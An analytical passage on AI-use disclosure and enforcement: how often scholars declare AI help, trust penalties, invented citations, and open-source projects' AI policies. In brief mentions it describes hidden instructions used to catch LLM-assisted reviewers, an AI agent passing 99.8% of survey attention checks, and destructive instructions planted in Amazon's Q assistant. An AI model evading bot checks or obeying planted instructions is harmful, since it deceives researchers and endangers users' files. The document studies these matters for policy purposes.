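| Tool | An unnamed LLM | Claude Code |
| Task | Refining the language "in various sections" | Writing code to run the extraction of declarations in parallel |
| Checking | Text "adheres to ethical guidelines" | Manual check that all the generated code was correct |
| Uses denied | Ideas, methods, experimental design, data analysis | Synthetic data, theoretical models, hypotheses |
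| Responsibility | Accepted | Accepted |

The repeated statement may be true of all 95 papers, but readers learn nothing from it about the particular paper they are reading, such as which sections the model rewrote or whether anyone compared the result with the draft. Mohapatra and Pruthi's readers, by contrast, know to look for AI mistakes in the code that gathered the data.

An honest declaration can be much less flattering. *AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026), an economics paper discussed below, credits three models by name and says that one of them, Gemini 4 Argon, drafted the text.

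Mohapatra and Pruthi also asked 109 computer scientists to rate, from 1 to 5, how necessary it was to disclose different uses of AI. Generating synthetic data scored 4.02, while editing for readability scored below 2.5. Ratings were about half a point higher when the AI system had done most of the work with loose supervision. Most respondents (71%) expected authors to accept responsibility for the result, but authors did so in only 23% of ICLR declarations and 2% of EMNLP ones. The researchers recruited respondents through their networks and mailing lists, so people with strong views on disclosure may be overrepresented.

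Among ICLR declarations, 96.5% mentioned editing and 2.1% mentioned synthetic data. Far more authors edit with AI than use it to generate datasets, so this difference doesn't show that they hide the more serious uses.

ICLR's suggested wording for 2027 closely follows a template that Mohapatra and Pruthi proposed. An author fills in which of the listed tasks involved AI, which did not, and how someone checked the output. A template could encourage more copying, but authors would find it harder to fill blanks about specific tasks and checks with one statement that suits 95 papers.

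### How often people disclose

Measured disclosure rates range from 0.1% to 64%, partly because researchers looked in different places. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) searched the methods and acknowledgements sections of published papers and statistically estimated how much AI content groups of papers contained. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) covers statements anywhere in an article except the reference list.

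Two studies used the answers that authors gave when submitting to medical journals. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) covered the JAMA Network, and *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) covered the BMJ Group. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared acknowledgements in *JAMA Network Open* with results from OriginalityAI's detector. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran Pangram on 186,507 online articles and checked 200 of the flagged ones by hand.

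| Study | Works counted | Share with a declaration | Estimated AI use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He and Bu | 75,172 papers published since 2023 | 0.1% (0.43% in early 2025) | About 17% in early 2025 |
| *What Changed in Engineering Writing* | Engineering articles from 2025 | 3.7% | Not compared here |
| Perlis and colleagues | 82,829 submissions, 2023–2025 | 2.7% | Not estimated |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | 25,114 submissions, 2024 | 5.7% | 50–76% of researchers, in surveys |
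| Wolfrath and colleagues | 7,251 articles, 2022–2025 | 0.2% | 2.7% flagged |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | 19,525 ICLR submissions | 64% | Not estimated |
| Russell and colleagues | 200 flagged newspaper articles | 3.5% | All flagged |

He and Bu's 0.1% is probably too low, because some journals put declarations in a separate section before the references, which their search didn't cover. Their estimate of a 40-to-1 gap between use and disclosure in early 2025 is probably too high for the same reason. He and Bu also can't tell polishing from generation, so the gap includes authors whose journals may not have required a declaration.

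The way a venue asks authors about AI use seems to matter a great deal to whether they disclose it. In engineering, declarations cluster at the publisher Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate statement. ICLR asked in the submission form and encouraged a separate section in the paper, and almost two-thirds of authors responded. A policy on a journal's website may achieve much less. About 70% of the journals He and Bu studied had an AI policy, and about two-thirds of the disclosing papers came from such journals. If the searched papers had a similar mix of journals, authors were no more likely to disclose where a policy existed. Even a direct question doesn't guarantee an answer, though. JAMA Network journals have asked every author since 2023, and the share declaring AI use had reached only 4.2% by May 2025.

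False positives lower the apparent disclosure rate in these comparisons by adding authors who had nothing to disclose. Wolfrath and colleagues found that OriginalityAI flagged 195 articles, of which six (3.1%) disclosed AI writing help. Another nine articles disclosed it without being flagged. In the months before ChatGPT, the detector flagged up to 2.2% of articles. If its false positive rate was 1%, about 73 of the 195 flags were wrong, and six of the remaining 122 articles disclosed AI help, or 5%. At 2.2%, about 160 flags were wrong and the disclosure rate rises to 17%.

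The detector caught only 40% of the articles that disclosed AI help. If it caught the same percentage of articles with undisclosed AI help, both groups are 2.5 times as large as they appear, but the share that disclosed is unchanged. That share would change only if the detector caught one group more often, for example because authors who disclose tend to edit more lightly.

False positives on unaided writing matter far less in AACR's journals, where Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, detected AI text in 23% of abstracts submitted in 2024, compared with 0.22% of those from before ChatGPT. Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, reports that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use, although AACR required it. Evanko and Di Natale couldn't distinguish edited or translated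 text from fully generated text, so some authors who didn't disclose may have used AI only to fix grammar and thought that too minor to mention.

In the newspaper study, Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022. At that rate, false positives would account for about 1% of the flagged articles in the main sample, or two of the 200. But Pangram labelled over 40% of the flagged articles "Mixed", and nobody outside the newsroom can tell whether AI drafted or edited the rest of such a text. Also, 186 of the 200 newspapers had no public AI policy, so most of the reporters who did not disclose AI use broke no published rule. Some of the study's authors work for Pangram Labs.

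Even an accurate detector of AI-written text would be a poor check on declarations about uses of AI other than writing. Fourie examined economics working papers from 24 series and found that about four in five declarations mentioned uses such as coding, data work or analysis. The detector flagged only about one in seven of the papers that disclosed AI use, and only about one in eight flagged papers disclosed it. The detector checked the introduction and part of the body, where using AI to clean data leaves no trace.

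Authors may disclose AI use selectively and be more willing to disclose the uses that readers mind least. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* cites a small sample in which around 80% of disclosing authors reported proofreading or editing and only about 3.5% reported generating text. Surveys of researchers suggest a less lopsided ratio of editing to generating text.

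### Whether disclosure lowers trust

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) provides the main evidence that disclosing AI use reduces trust. In 13 experiments, people consistently placed less trust in someone who disclosed using AI than in someone who didn't. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that the experiments had over 5,000 participants and gives three of the effects. Students' trust fell by 16% when a professor disclosed using AI for grading, investors' trust in a firm fell by 18% when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20% when the designers disclosed it.

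Disclosing AI use reduced trust even among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, though by less. Trust also fell when disclosure was compulsory, and when people disclosed that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed the output. It fell more when a third party exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it.

Schilke and Reimann (2026), in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, tested an explanation for this penalty. In their account, AI use makes someone's way of working seem less normal, which makes the person seem less committed to the job and then less authentic. The results of an experiment with written scenarios were consistent with this sequence. If the explanation is right, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes normal, though the experiments don't show how fast.

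Part of the lost trust may be reasonable, because a student who learns that software graded an essay also learns something about how carefully the professor read it. The experiments show that people who disclose AI use are trusted less, but they do not show that the audience is wrong to react this way.

Other studies find smaller effects or none, particularly when participants judge the work instead of the person. *LLM or Human?* (2026), by Nil-Jana Akpinar and colleagues, concerns research abstracts with different disclosures. According to Mohapatra and Pruthi's summary, participants rated human-written abstracts edited by an LLM highest for clarity, and abstracts written entirely by an LLM lowest for quality and trust. The paper also cites earlier work by Rae, in which a label didn't change people's trust in the quality of a text but made them see its creator as less qualified. Readers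 may therefore approve of an edited abstract and still think less of its author.

In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) varied how much detail a disclosure gave about AI's role in news writing. They found that not every disclosure reduced trust, and they describe a trade-off between readers' wish for more information and their trust in the article. A longer declaration therefore isn't a reliable way to regain readers' trust, even if they ask for one.

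### Labelled, unlabelled and assisted work

Earlier studies reviewed in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* found that an AI label made people believe true headlines less, because they assumed AI had done everything. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes older research on news, in which readers preferred articles described as human-written to identical ones described as computer-written. Yet in a blind comparison, readers found the computer-written articles more credible.

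However, Russell and colleagues cite research in which labels often failed to make AI-written messages less persuasive. A reader can trust the source less and still accept the argument, particularly if it gives reasons the reader can judge.

If labels become common, readers might take an unlabelled text for human work and believe it more. The evidence is thin, and some of it suggests the opposite. In Akpinar and colleagues' study, participants speculated about where an abstract came from when it had no disclosure, while a disclosure removed the suspicion and raised trust. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites a finding that people distrust AI writing when they believe that some of the content is AI-generated and some isn't. On Amazon, for example, readers can suspect any book. Neither result shows what would happen under a widely obeyed labelling law, when a missing label would be more informative.

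People distinguish between AI-assisted and AI-generated work. In a survey that Russell and colleagues cite, 19% of respondents were comfortable with news made mostly by AI and 30% with news that mixed AI and human work. Akpinar and colleagues' participants made a similar distinction, but Schilke and Reimann's participants still penalised AI proofreading. The distinction reduces the penalty in some settings but doesn't reliably remove it.

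AI systems that review papers show the same pattern more sharply. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports no evidence that they penalised authors for disclosing AI assistance. Some gave lower scores when the disclosure said that an AI agent had run the experiments under the authors' review, and all did when it said that AI had done all the work. The finding on AI assistance is good news for authors at venues that use AI reviewers, but it doesn't show how human reviewers would react.

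### Who pays for honesty

Suppose an author has used AI in a permitted way and is deciding whether to say so. Disclosing costs the author an amount of trust *d*. Staying silent costs a larger amount *e*, but only if someone exposes the author, which happens with probability *q*. Considering reputation alone, disclosure is the better choice only if

*q* > *d* / *e*.

If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, disclosing preserves more trust on average only when the chance of exposure is above 50%. Few institutions detect undisclosed use nearly that often. Judging by the later survey, ICML's hidden instructions caught about one in six of the reviewers who broke its ban. At that rate, exposure would have to reduce trust about six times as much as disclosure for disclosing to be the better choice. An author who did not disclose LLM use in a sound paper faced even less risk at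 ICLR. It said in 2025 that it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed LLM use, but only where a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references.

Students also have to decide whether to disclose AI use. A study by Vetter and colleagues, summarised by the University of Economics – Varna, found that students who disclosed it were more likely to be accused of misconduct than those who hid it. This doesn't prove that disclosure caused the accusations, since students who disclose may have used AI more heavily, but students who hear about the finding still have a reason not to disclose.

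Stricter rules can further discourage authors from declaring AI use. In August 2026 JAMA told authors not to use AI to generate opinion pieces or letters to the editor, according to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026). Perlis and colleagues had found that letters and Viewpoints, a type of opinion article, were more likely than original research to include a declaration of AI use. Someone who declares that AI wrote a letter now admits to breaking a rule, so declarations could fall even if AI use doesn't.

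Authors who still disclose AI use are likely to be the more careful ones, and readers may draw the wrong conclusion from their disclosure. Suppose that 80 out of 100 authors used AI and half of those 80 checked its output. Suppose also that 60% of the careful users disclose, compared with 20% of the careless ones. These percentages are invented, but they fit the idea that careful people also tend to follow disclosure rules.

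| | Authors who disclose | Authors who don't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used AI and checked its output | 24 | 16 |
| Used AI and didn't check | 8 | 32 |
| Didn't use AI | 0 | 20 |
| Share who didn't check | 25% | 47% |

A reader who trusts the silent authors more would be making a mistake, though this would not have been true when AI use was rare. If only 20 of the 100 authors had used AI, careless users would still make up 25% of those who disclosed, but only 9% of the silent authors, most of whom had written unaided. Distrusting disclosure could therefore have been sensible in 2023 but misguided by 2026.

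Compulsory disclosure would remove the unfairness, but disclosure would no longer help readers judge whether an author had checked the AI's output. If all 80 AI users made the same statement, half of those disclosing would be careless, the same proportion as among AI users in general. Readers would learn only who had used AI, which most authors now do. The statement that appeared in 95 ICLR submissions shows how little effort an author needs to meet such a requirement.

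ICLR's 64% disclosure rate counts against the simplest version of this argument, which implies that hardly anyone would disclose. Many authors evidently follow a disclosure rule when a form includes the question, even if they are unlikely to get caught. But nearly all of those who disclosed reported editing, which the computer scientists in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey rated among the uses least in need of disclosure, so they probably lost little by being honest. An author whose main idea came from a model has a stronger incentive to stay silent.

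### Whether a false declaration is easier to prove

Defenders of declarations can reply that a statement creates accountability even if readers learn little from it. An author who says "I did not use AI" and is then shown to have used it has made a false statement to the editor, and can't claim to have been unsure where polishing ends and generation begins. The dissertation student who admitted in an oral examination to undeclared AI use couldn't claim this either. NeurIPS relied on the same reasoning when it set a lower rejection threshold for authors who had denied using AI.

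The reply is strongest for complete denials, because any reliable evidence of AI use contradicts them. It is much weaker for the usual declaration, that an LLM improved the language. A detector's flag is consistent with that declaration even if the AI also wrote the argument. To show that the declaration was false, an editor would need drafts, chat logs or a confession, the same evidence needed to prove the underlying breach. Accepting responsibility also adds little at a venue like ICLR, which holds authors responsible for false claims whether or not they declare AI use.

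Declarations can be designed so that more of their claims are checkable. ICLR's 2027 template asks authors to say which of the listed tasks they did without AI. Mohapatra and Pruthi's respondents considered this the least necessary detail, but it may be the most useful for enforcement. If authors say they proposed the hypothesis without AI, for example, a chat log in which a model proposes it would directly disprove their statement. A claim that two named authors tested the code is also easier to investigate than a claim that everyone followed ethical guidelines.

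ICLR applies this idea to reviewers as well. They must write an initial self-report without AI, and ICLR treats a substantial mismatch between it and the final review as misrepresentation. An organiser can compare the two documents without a detector. The check isn't conclusive, because reviewers can change their minds after rereading a paper, and a dishonest reviewer could copy a chatbot's opinions into both documents.

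Accountability also depends on someone checking declarations. Schilke and Reimann wrote in Stuff (2025) that the threat of exposure can motivate people to disclose AI use if an organisation strictly enforces its policy. Detectors could create that threat, but where most honest authors use AI, strict enforcement would also mean questioning many people who hadn't declared a minor edit. Random requests for drafts would put the same pressure on every author, and could test whether a declaration was true instead of only whether AI was involved.

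Venues can also make honest disclosure less risky for authors. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest that reviewers not see disclosures of language help, since declaring a translation can reveal that an author isn't a native English speaker. An editor could still see the full declaration and publish it with the accepted paper. Mohapatra and Pruthi also point out that an author makes a declaration before any accusation, so it can count in the author's favour if a detector later flags permitted editing. This helps only if the venue promises not to penalise the permitted uses that authors disclose.

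## Checking for the harm itself instead of AI use

Detectors, watermarks and declarations show at best that AI was involved, so an institution still has to work out whether anyone did anything wrong. It could instead prohibit the misconduct itself, without mentioning AI, and look for evidence of that misconduct. ICLR's 2026 policy partly does this. It prohibits authors and reviewers from making false claims, fabricating data or misrepresenting results, whether or not they use an LLM.

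A paper whose references are all real is equally likely to pass a reference check whether its author wrote it unaided or had AI polish every sentence. In the notation of the base-rate calculation, *f*ₐ equals *f*ₕ, so a flag remains just as informative as legitimate AI use spreads. But checking for the harm itself requires comparing the text with something outside it, such as a library catalogue or the results of a software test, and sometimes nothing suitable exists.

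### References that don't exist

An invented reference is the easiest of these harms to check for, because the cited work either exists or it doesn't. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four large collections. Some references had no match even before ChatGPT, because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers counted only the rise above that baseline. They estimate that LLMs added 146,932 invented references to these collections in 2025, assuming trends up to August continued. In August the rate was 0.39% of references on arXiv, which hosts preprints in mathematics, physics and computing, and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and humanities.

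This method measures the size of the problem but doesn't identify which references are false. Before a final search of Google Scholar, 1.54% of references (about 1.7 million) had no match, far more than LLMs can plausibly have invented. If real references go unmatched at about that rate, independently of each other, a paper with 40 real references has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm.

ICLR therefore had people check its flags in 2026. Its software wrongly flagged some real references, such as foreign works whose titles the authors had translated into English. Area chairs, who oversee groups of submissions, checked the flagged references first and the program chairs checked them again, so at least three people reviewed each flagged paper. The conference rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference and let authors appeal. These papers were among the 779 it rejected for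 procedural or content violations, out of 19,525 submissions.

Most invented references get past existing safeguards. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of them passed arXiv's moderators. They also checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Journals could catch many of these without testing for AI.

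Knowing about AI use still helps a little. Papers with more signs of LLM writing had more invented references, so a journal with limited time could check those papers first. AI use may also affect the penalty. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) argues that inserting unverified references to non-existent works is indistinguishable from falsification, a recognised form of scientific misconduct. The effect on readers is the same, but someone who pastes in a model's list may only have been careless, while someone who makes up a source by hand knows it is false. An invented reference also doesn't prove that a model was involved, since *GhostCite* (2026) reports that early studies of citation errors had already found references to sources that didn't exist.

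Courts can also act on a false citation without finding out where it came from. On 4 December 2026, in *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a lawyer's brief. The lawyer admitted not checking them properly but denied using generative AI to write that section, as Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports. The court removed the citations and accompanying arguments, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel. It didn't decide where the citations came from, yet a commercial tracker of AI failures listed the case as an AI incident.

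Counts of such cases are therefore better evidence about false citations than about AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a public database of more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide that involve AI-fabricated material, mostly from people representing themselves. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 British cases, but some are only suspected.

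A real reference can also mislead. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who cited real cases but attributed nonexistent quotations to them. After learning of the mistake, the lawyer filed a new version that dropped the quotation marks but still misdescribed the decisions. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500. Software that only checks whether a case exists would have passed both versions. To find the error, someone has to read the decision, which takes far more work than a database search.

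### Fabricated data, bulk submissions and false names

Most evidence of fabricated data comes from outside the paper, from raw files, instrument logs, or the people and companies supposedly studied. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced that it had no confidence in the data behind a doctoral student's economics paper, which reported on 1,018 scientists at a single company. The university cited privacy law and did not say what its review had found. A reader deciding whether to rely on the paper does not need to know whether software or a person produced the numbers. AI may still change what journals need to request, because a model could avoid the patterns that people often leave when they invent data, such as too many round numbers. Original records may then become more important than statistical checks. Synthetic data is legitimate if the authors label it as synthetic.

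Organisers can identify bulk submissions by counting or comparing papers. ICLR reported possible cases of authors submitting several slightly different versions of one paper, some perhaps paraphrased by an LLM. An organiser can compare two such papers and see that they report the same experiment. Knowing that an LLM did the paraphrasing mainly helps the organiser choose a search method, because software that matches phrases will miss reworded copies.

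Sometimes the problem is a large number of low-quality submissions. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, ended the project's cash rewards for security reports in January 2026. He wrote that the share of reports describing a real vulnerability had once been above 15% but fell below 5% in 2025. Stenberg blamed much of the decline on AI, but a maintainer could have calculated both percentages without knowing whether AI wrote any of the reports.

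People were sending public comments under false names well before ChatGPT. In 2021 New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments that the Federal Communications Commission received in 2017 on its internet rules were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million of them using made-up names. Other comments carried the names of real people who hadn't agreed to them, which an agency can detect by contacting those people. If 10% of the names are false, contacting 50 at random gives a 99.5% chance of including at least one false name. An AI-text detector would be the wrong tool here, because it could flag a sincere letter that a citizen had a chatbot tidy up and miss a forged comment that a lobbyist wrote by hand.

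### How software projects handle AI-written code

Software provides the fullest test of checking for the harm itself. At a firm like Anthropic, where Claude writes more than 90% of code contributions, knowing that AI was used does almost nothing to help identify illegitimate work. Code also gives reviewers better evidence than prose does, because they can run it and see whether it works. But open-source projects, which let anyone read their code and propose changes, disagree about whether checking the code is enough.

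Some open-source projects ban AI-generated contributions. The council of Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, voted unanimously in April 2024 to forbid content created with language-based AI tools, as Górny announced in *AI policy approved*. His reasons included copyright, plausible-looking nonsense and AI's energy use, according to heise's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code*. On 11 November 2026 the website Open Source Says No listed 22 projects with bans, including the programming language Zig and QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware. QEMU declines contributions that are merely "believed" to include or derive from AI-generated content. That is a low standard of proof, but a volunteer loses much less when a project rejects a proposed change than a student does when a university expels them.

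A partial ban is harder to apply than a complete one. Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl (2026), in *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs*, report that members of the code-hosting association Codeberg voted 358 to 144 to exclude "vibe-coded" projects. The new terms cover projects that consist mostly of AI-written code. Ronacher (2026), in *Codeberg Divides*, questions whether anyone can tell what "mostly" means in code that people keep changing, and says he couldn't reliably assign authorship percentages to many of his own recent projects. He suggests that Codeberg either ban LLMs completely or, if it wants to stop spam and heavy server use, write rules against those.

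In 2026 the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, began asking contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag to patches made with AI. In July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* removed the requirement to name the model, arguing that naming it gave companies free advertising. By October only about 10% of the 18,533 changes in the coming version carried the tag, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), though developers believed that AI use was much more common. If half of all the changes had involved AI, then 44% of the untagged changes would have involved it.

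On the kernel mailing list, one developer argued that the tag was unenforceable, since contributors could simply deny using an LLM, and that it penalised those who told the truth. Another replied that contributors who hid their AI use would lose the trust of maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to accept. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, defended the tag that July as already useful for many patches, but by October he supported removing it. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* page no longer mentioned it in November.

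Linux kernel maintainers still want to know about AI use. Under the *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, contributors should describe which tools they used, for which parts, and how they tested the result. The guidelines exempt spelling corrections and automatic completion of names. They don't exempt a translated description of a change, though the EU's marking law would. One maintainer explained that the purpose was to decide how to review a patch, not to collect statistics. For example, a fluent explanation is weaker evidence that the contributor understands the code if a model wrote the explanation.

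LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that without the tag nobody will easily know whether an LLM introduced a serious defect. This objection would be stronger if contributors had used the tag reliably. The post also argues that companies could escape the kernel's licence, because US copyright doesn't protect AI-generated material and nobody will know which parts people wrote. This is a real reason to record which code came from AI, although the kernel's decades of human-written code would still be protected.

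The kernel's main safeguard, the "Signed-off-by" line, is older than the tag. Contributors add it to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. AI agents must not add this line, and the person who signs must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. Anyone who uses AI to find a nontrivial bug must also try to produce a reproducer, a way to trigger the bug on demand. They must then write, build and test a fix, and say what they couldn't test. Maintainers may reject a submission without a detailed review if the contributor can't explain and defend it.

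LLVM, a project that makes tools for building compilers, also lets contributors use AI if they read all of its output first and can answer questions about it. They must label substantial AI-generated content, but only to help reviewers. A maintainer who suspects a breach asks the contributor to explain why the change is worth reviewing, rather than prove that a person wrote it. Developers of Debian, another version of Linux, voted in August 2026 to encourage disclosure without requiring it, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*.

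| Project | May contributors use AI? | Must they disclose it? | Grounds for rejecting a change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gentoo (2024 rule) | No | Doesn't arise | Any help from language-based AI |
| QEMU | No | Doesn't arise | Maintainers believe it derives from AI output |
| LLVM | Yes, if they review all output | Yes, if AI generated a substantial amount | Reviewing it would cost more than it is worth |
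| Linux kernel | Yes | Expected, but with no standard tag | Maintainer's discretion, including when the submitter can't explain it |
| Debian | Yes, if they review all output | No, only encouraged | Poor quality or licensing problems |

Holding the submitter responsible works only if reviewers have time to check. Pogorelec cites a study in which the company OX Security examined more than 300 code repositories and found that AI-written code was no worse, line for line, than human code. Problems arose because there was more of it and teams cut back on reading and testing. Debian added no new check to deal with this. Responsibility also means less to a stranger with a new account than to a contributor with a reputation in the project.

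The evidence that a change was unauthorised is a record of who had permission to make it. In July 2025 an attacker added instructions to delete users' files to Amazon's Q coding assistant, an editor add-on with nearly a million installs. Amazon said an error in the code had stopped the instructions from running. It traced the breach to an access credential with too many permissions, so a rule about AI authorship would not have prevented it.

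### Where human origin is the point

Some work loses its purpose if AI does it, however good the result. An unaided examination is the clearest case. On a smaller scale, LLVM forbids using AI on tasks labelled "good first issue", which the project sets aside to help newcomers learn. A model's fix might pass every test, but it would leave newcomers with one fewer task to learn from.

A survey researcher who asks for people's opinions has no outside fact to check the answers against. The political scientist Sean Westwood reported in 2025 that an AI agent he had built to fill in questionnaires passed 99.8% of the attention checks that researchers use to screen out careless or automated answers. Pollsters may have to recruit people through channels where someone can confirm they exist, or interview them in person. A respondent who uses software to translate a sincere answer still does no harm.

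Personal testimony is similar, because a court wants the witness's own account. An English police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked for a victim statement that would "make a judge or reader weep". The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way, although it dismissed the offender's challenge to a four-year sentence. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) includes this among at least 25 cases that year with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. The statement would also have been improper if the officer had written it without AI, and using a program to transcribe the interviews needn't interfere with the witness's account.

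In contests for human work, the rule is closer to a ban on AI use itself, because entrants compete on how they made something as well as on the result. Organisers can ask finalists for camera files, sketches or drafts, or have them work in front of judges. They also need to say whether the ban covers noise reduction and spell-checking, or they could disqualify people for using tools built into phones and word processors.

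### When checking costs more than producing

The case against relying on substance is that reviewers can't keep up. AI has made it cheap to produce a plausible paper or bug report, while a person may still need hours to find the flaw. NeurIPS's chairs defended their use of a detector partly on these grounds. LLVM calls a change "extractive" if reviewing and merging it costs the project more than it gains. Let *p* be the chance that a submission is useful, *V* its value if it is, and *C* the cost of reviewing it. Reviewing is worthwhile only if

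*pV* > *C*.

If a valid security report is worth ten times the effort of reviewing a report, reviewing is worthwhile only when more than 10% of reports are valid. On that assumption, reviewing curl's reports went from a gain to a loss when the valid share fell from over 15% to under 5%. A quick test for AI authorship could then protect reviewers, even if it rejected some good work, provided that AI-written submissions were much less likely to be useful. That isn't true of all AI-written code, judging by the OX Security findings.

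Projects can also lower *C*. A maintainer can run a reproducer in minutes, whereas disproving a vague claim might take a day, so the kernel's rule moves most of the work to the person making the claim. LLVM treats a machine-checked proof attached to one change as a strong sign that the change is correct. AI can do some of the checking too. Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that kernel developers run several models on each patch to try to weed out the models' false findings. AI checking works best where a person can quickly confirm what a model finds, so it helps less with a position paper, whose weakness may be a matter of judgement.

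Submission limits reduce the number of reviews, not the work each one takes. They apply equally to everyone, but they restrict prolific honest authors and give others a reason to submit under several names. Debian has a more flexible version for mass bug reports and large batches of patches. Contributors should discuss these with the project first, and a person must take responsibility for them.

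A deposit discourages people who know their submissions are probably worthless. Suppose a valid bug report earns $500 and the sender forfeits a deposit if the report is invalid. Someone whose reports are valid 5% of the time loses money on average if the deposit is more than about $26. With a $26 deposit, someone who is right 60% of the time still makes about $290 per report on average. But $26 means much more to a student in a poor country than to a company, so a project might waive the deposit for people with a good record or return it after an honest mistake.

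Identity checks make limits and deposits harder to evade, and they directly address comments filed under false names. But they don't show who wrote the text, and they can silence people with good reason to stay anonymous, such as an employee commenting on a rule that affects their employer. An agency could privately check a random sample of commenters and publish comments without names. This would hide most people's identities from the public, but a leak could still expose them.

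Detectors can be useful in this system if they only help choose what to examine. In 2026 ICLR ran two detectors on more than 75,000 reviews and told area chairs which ones both had flagged as entirely LLM-generated. The chairs considered this alongside other signs of a poor review, and the conference said it didn't want to penalise reviewers whose judgements were sound. Suppose 10% of all reviews are careless, but 20% of flagged ones are. An area chair with time to reread 100 reviews would find 20 careless ones by choosing flagged reviews and 10 by choosing at random. But a chair who looked only at flagged reviews would miss careless reviewers who wrote unaided, and might judge a sound review more harshly because of the flag. A conference could reduce both problems by mixing flagged reviews with randomly chosen ones and not telling the chair which are which.
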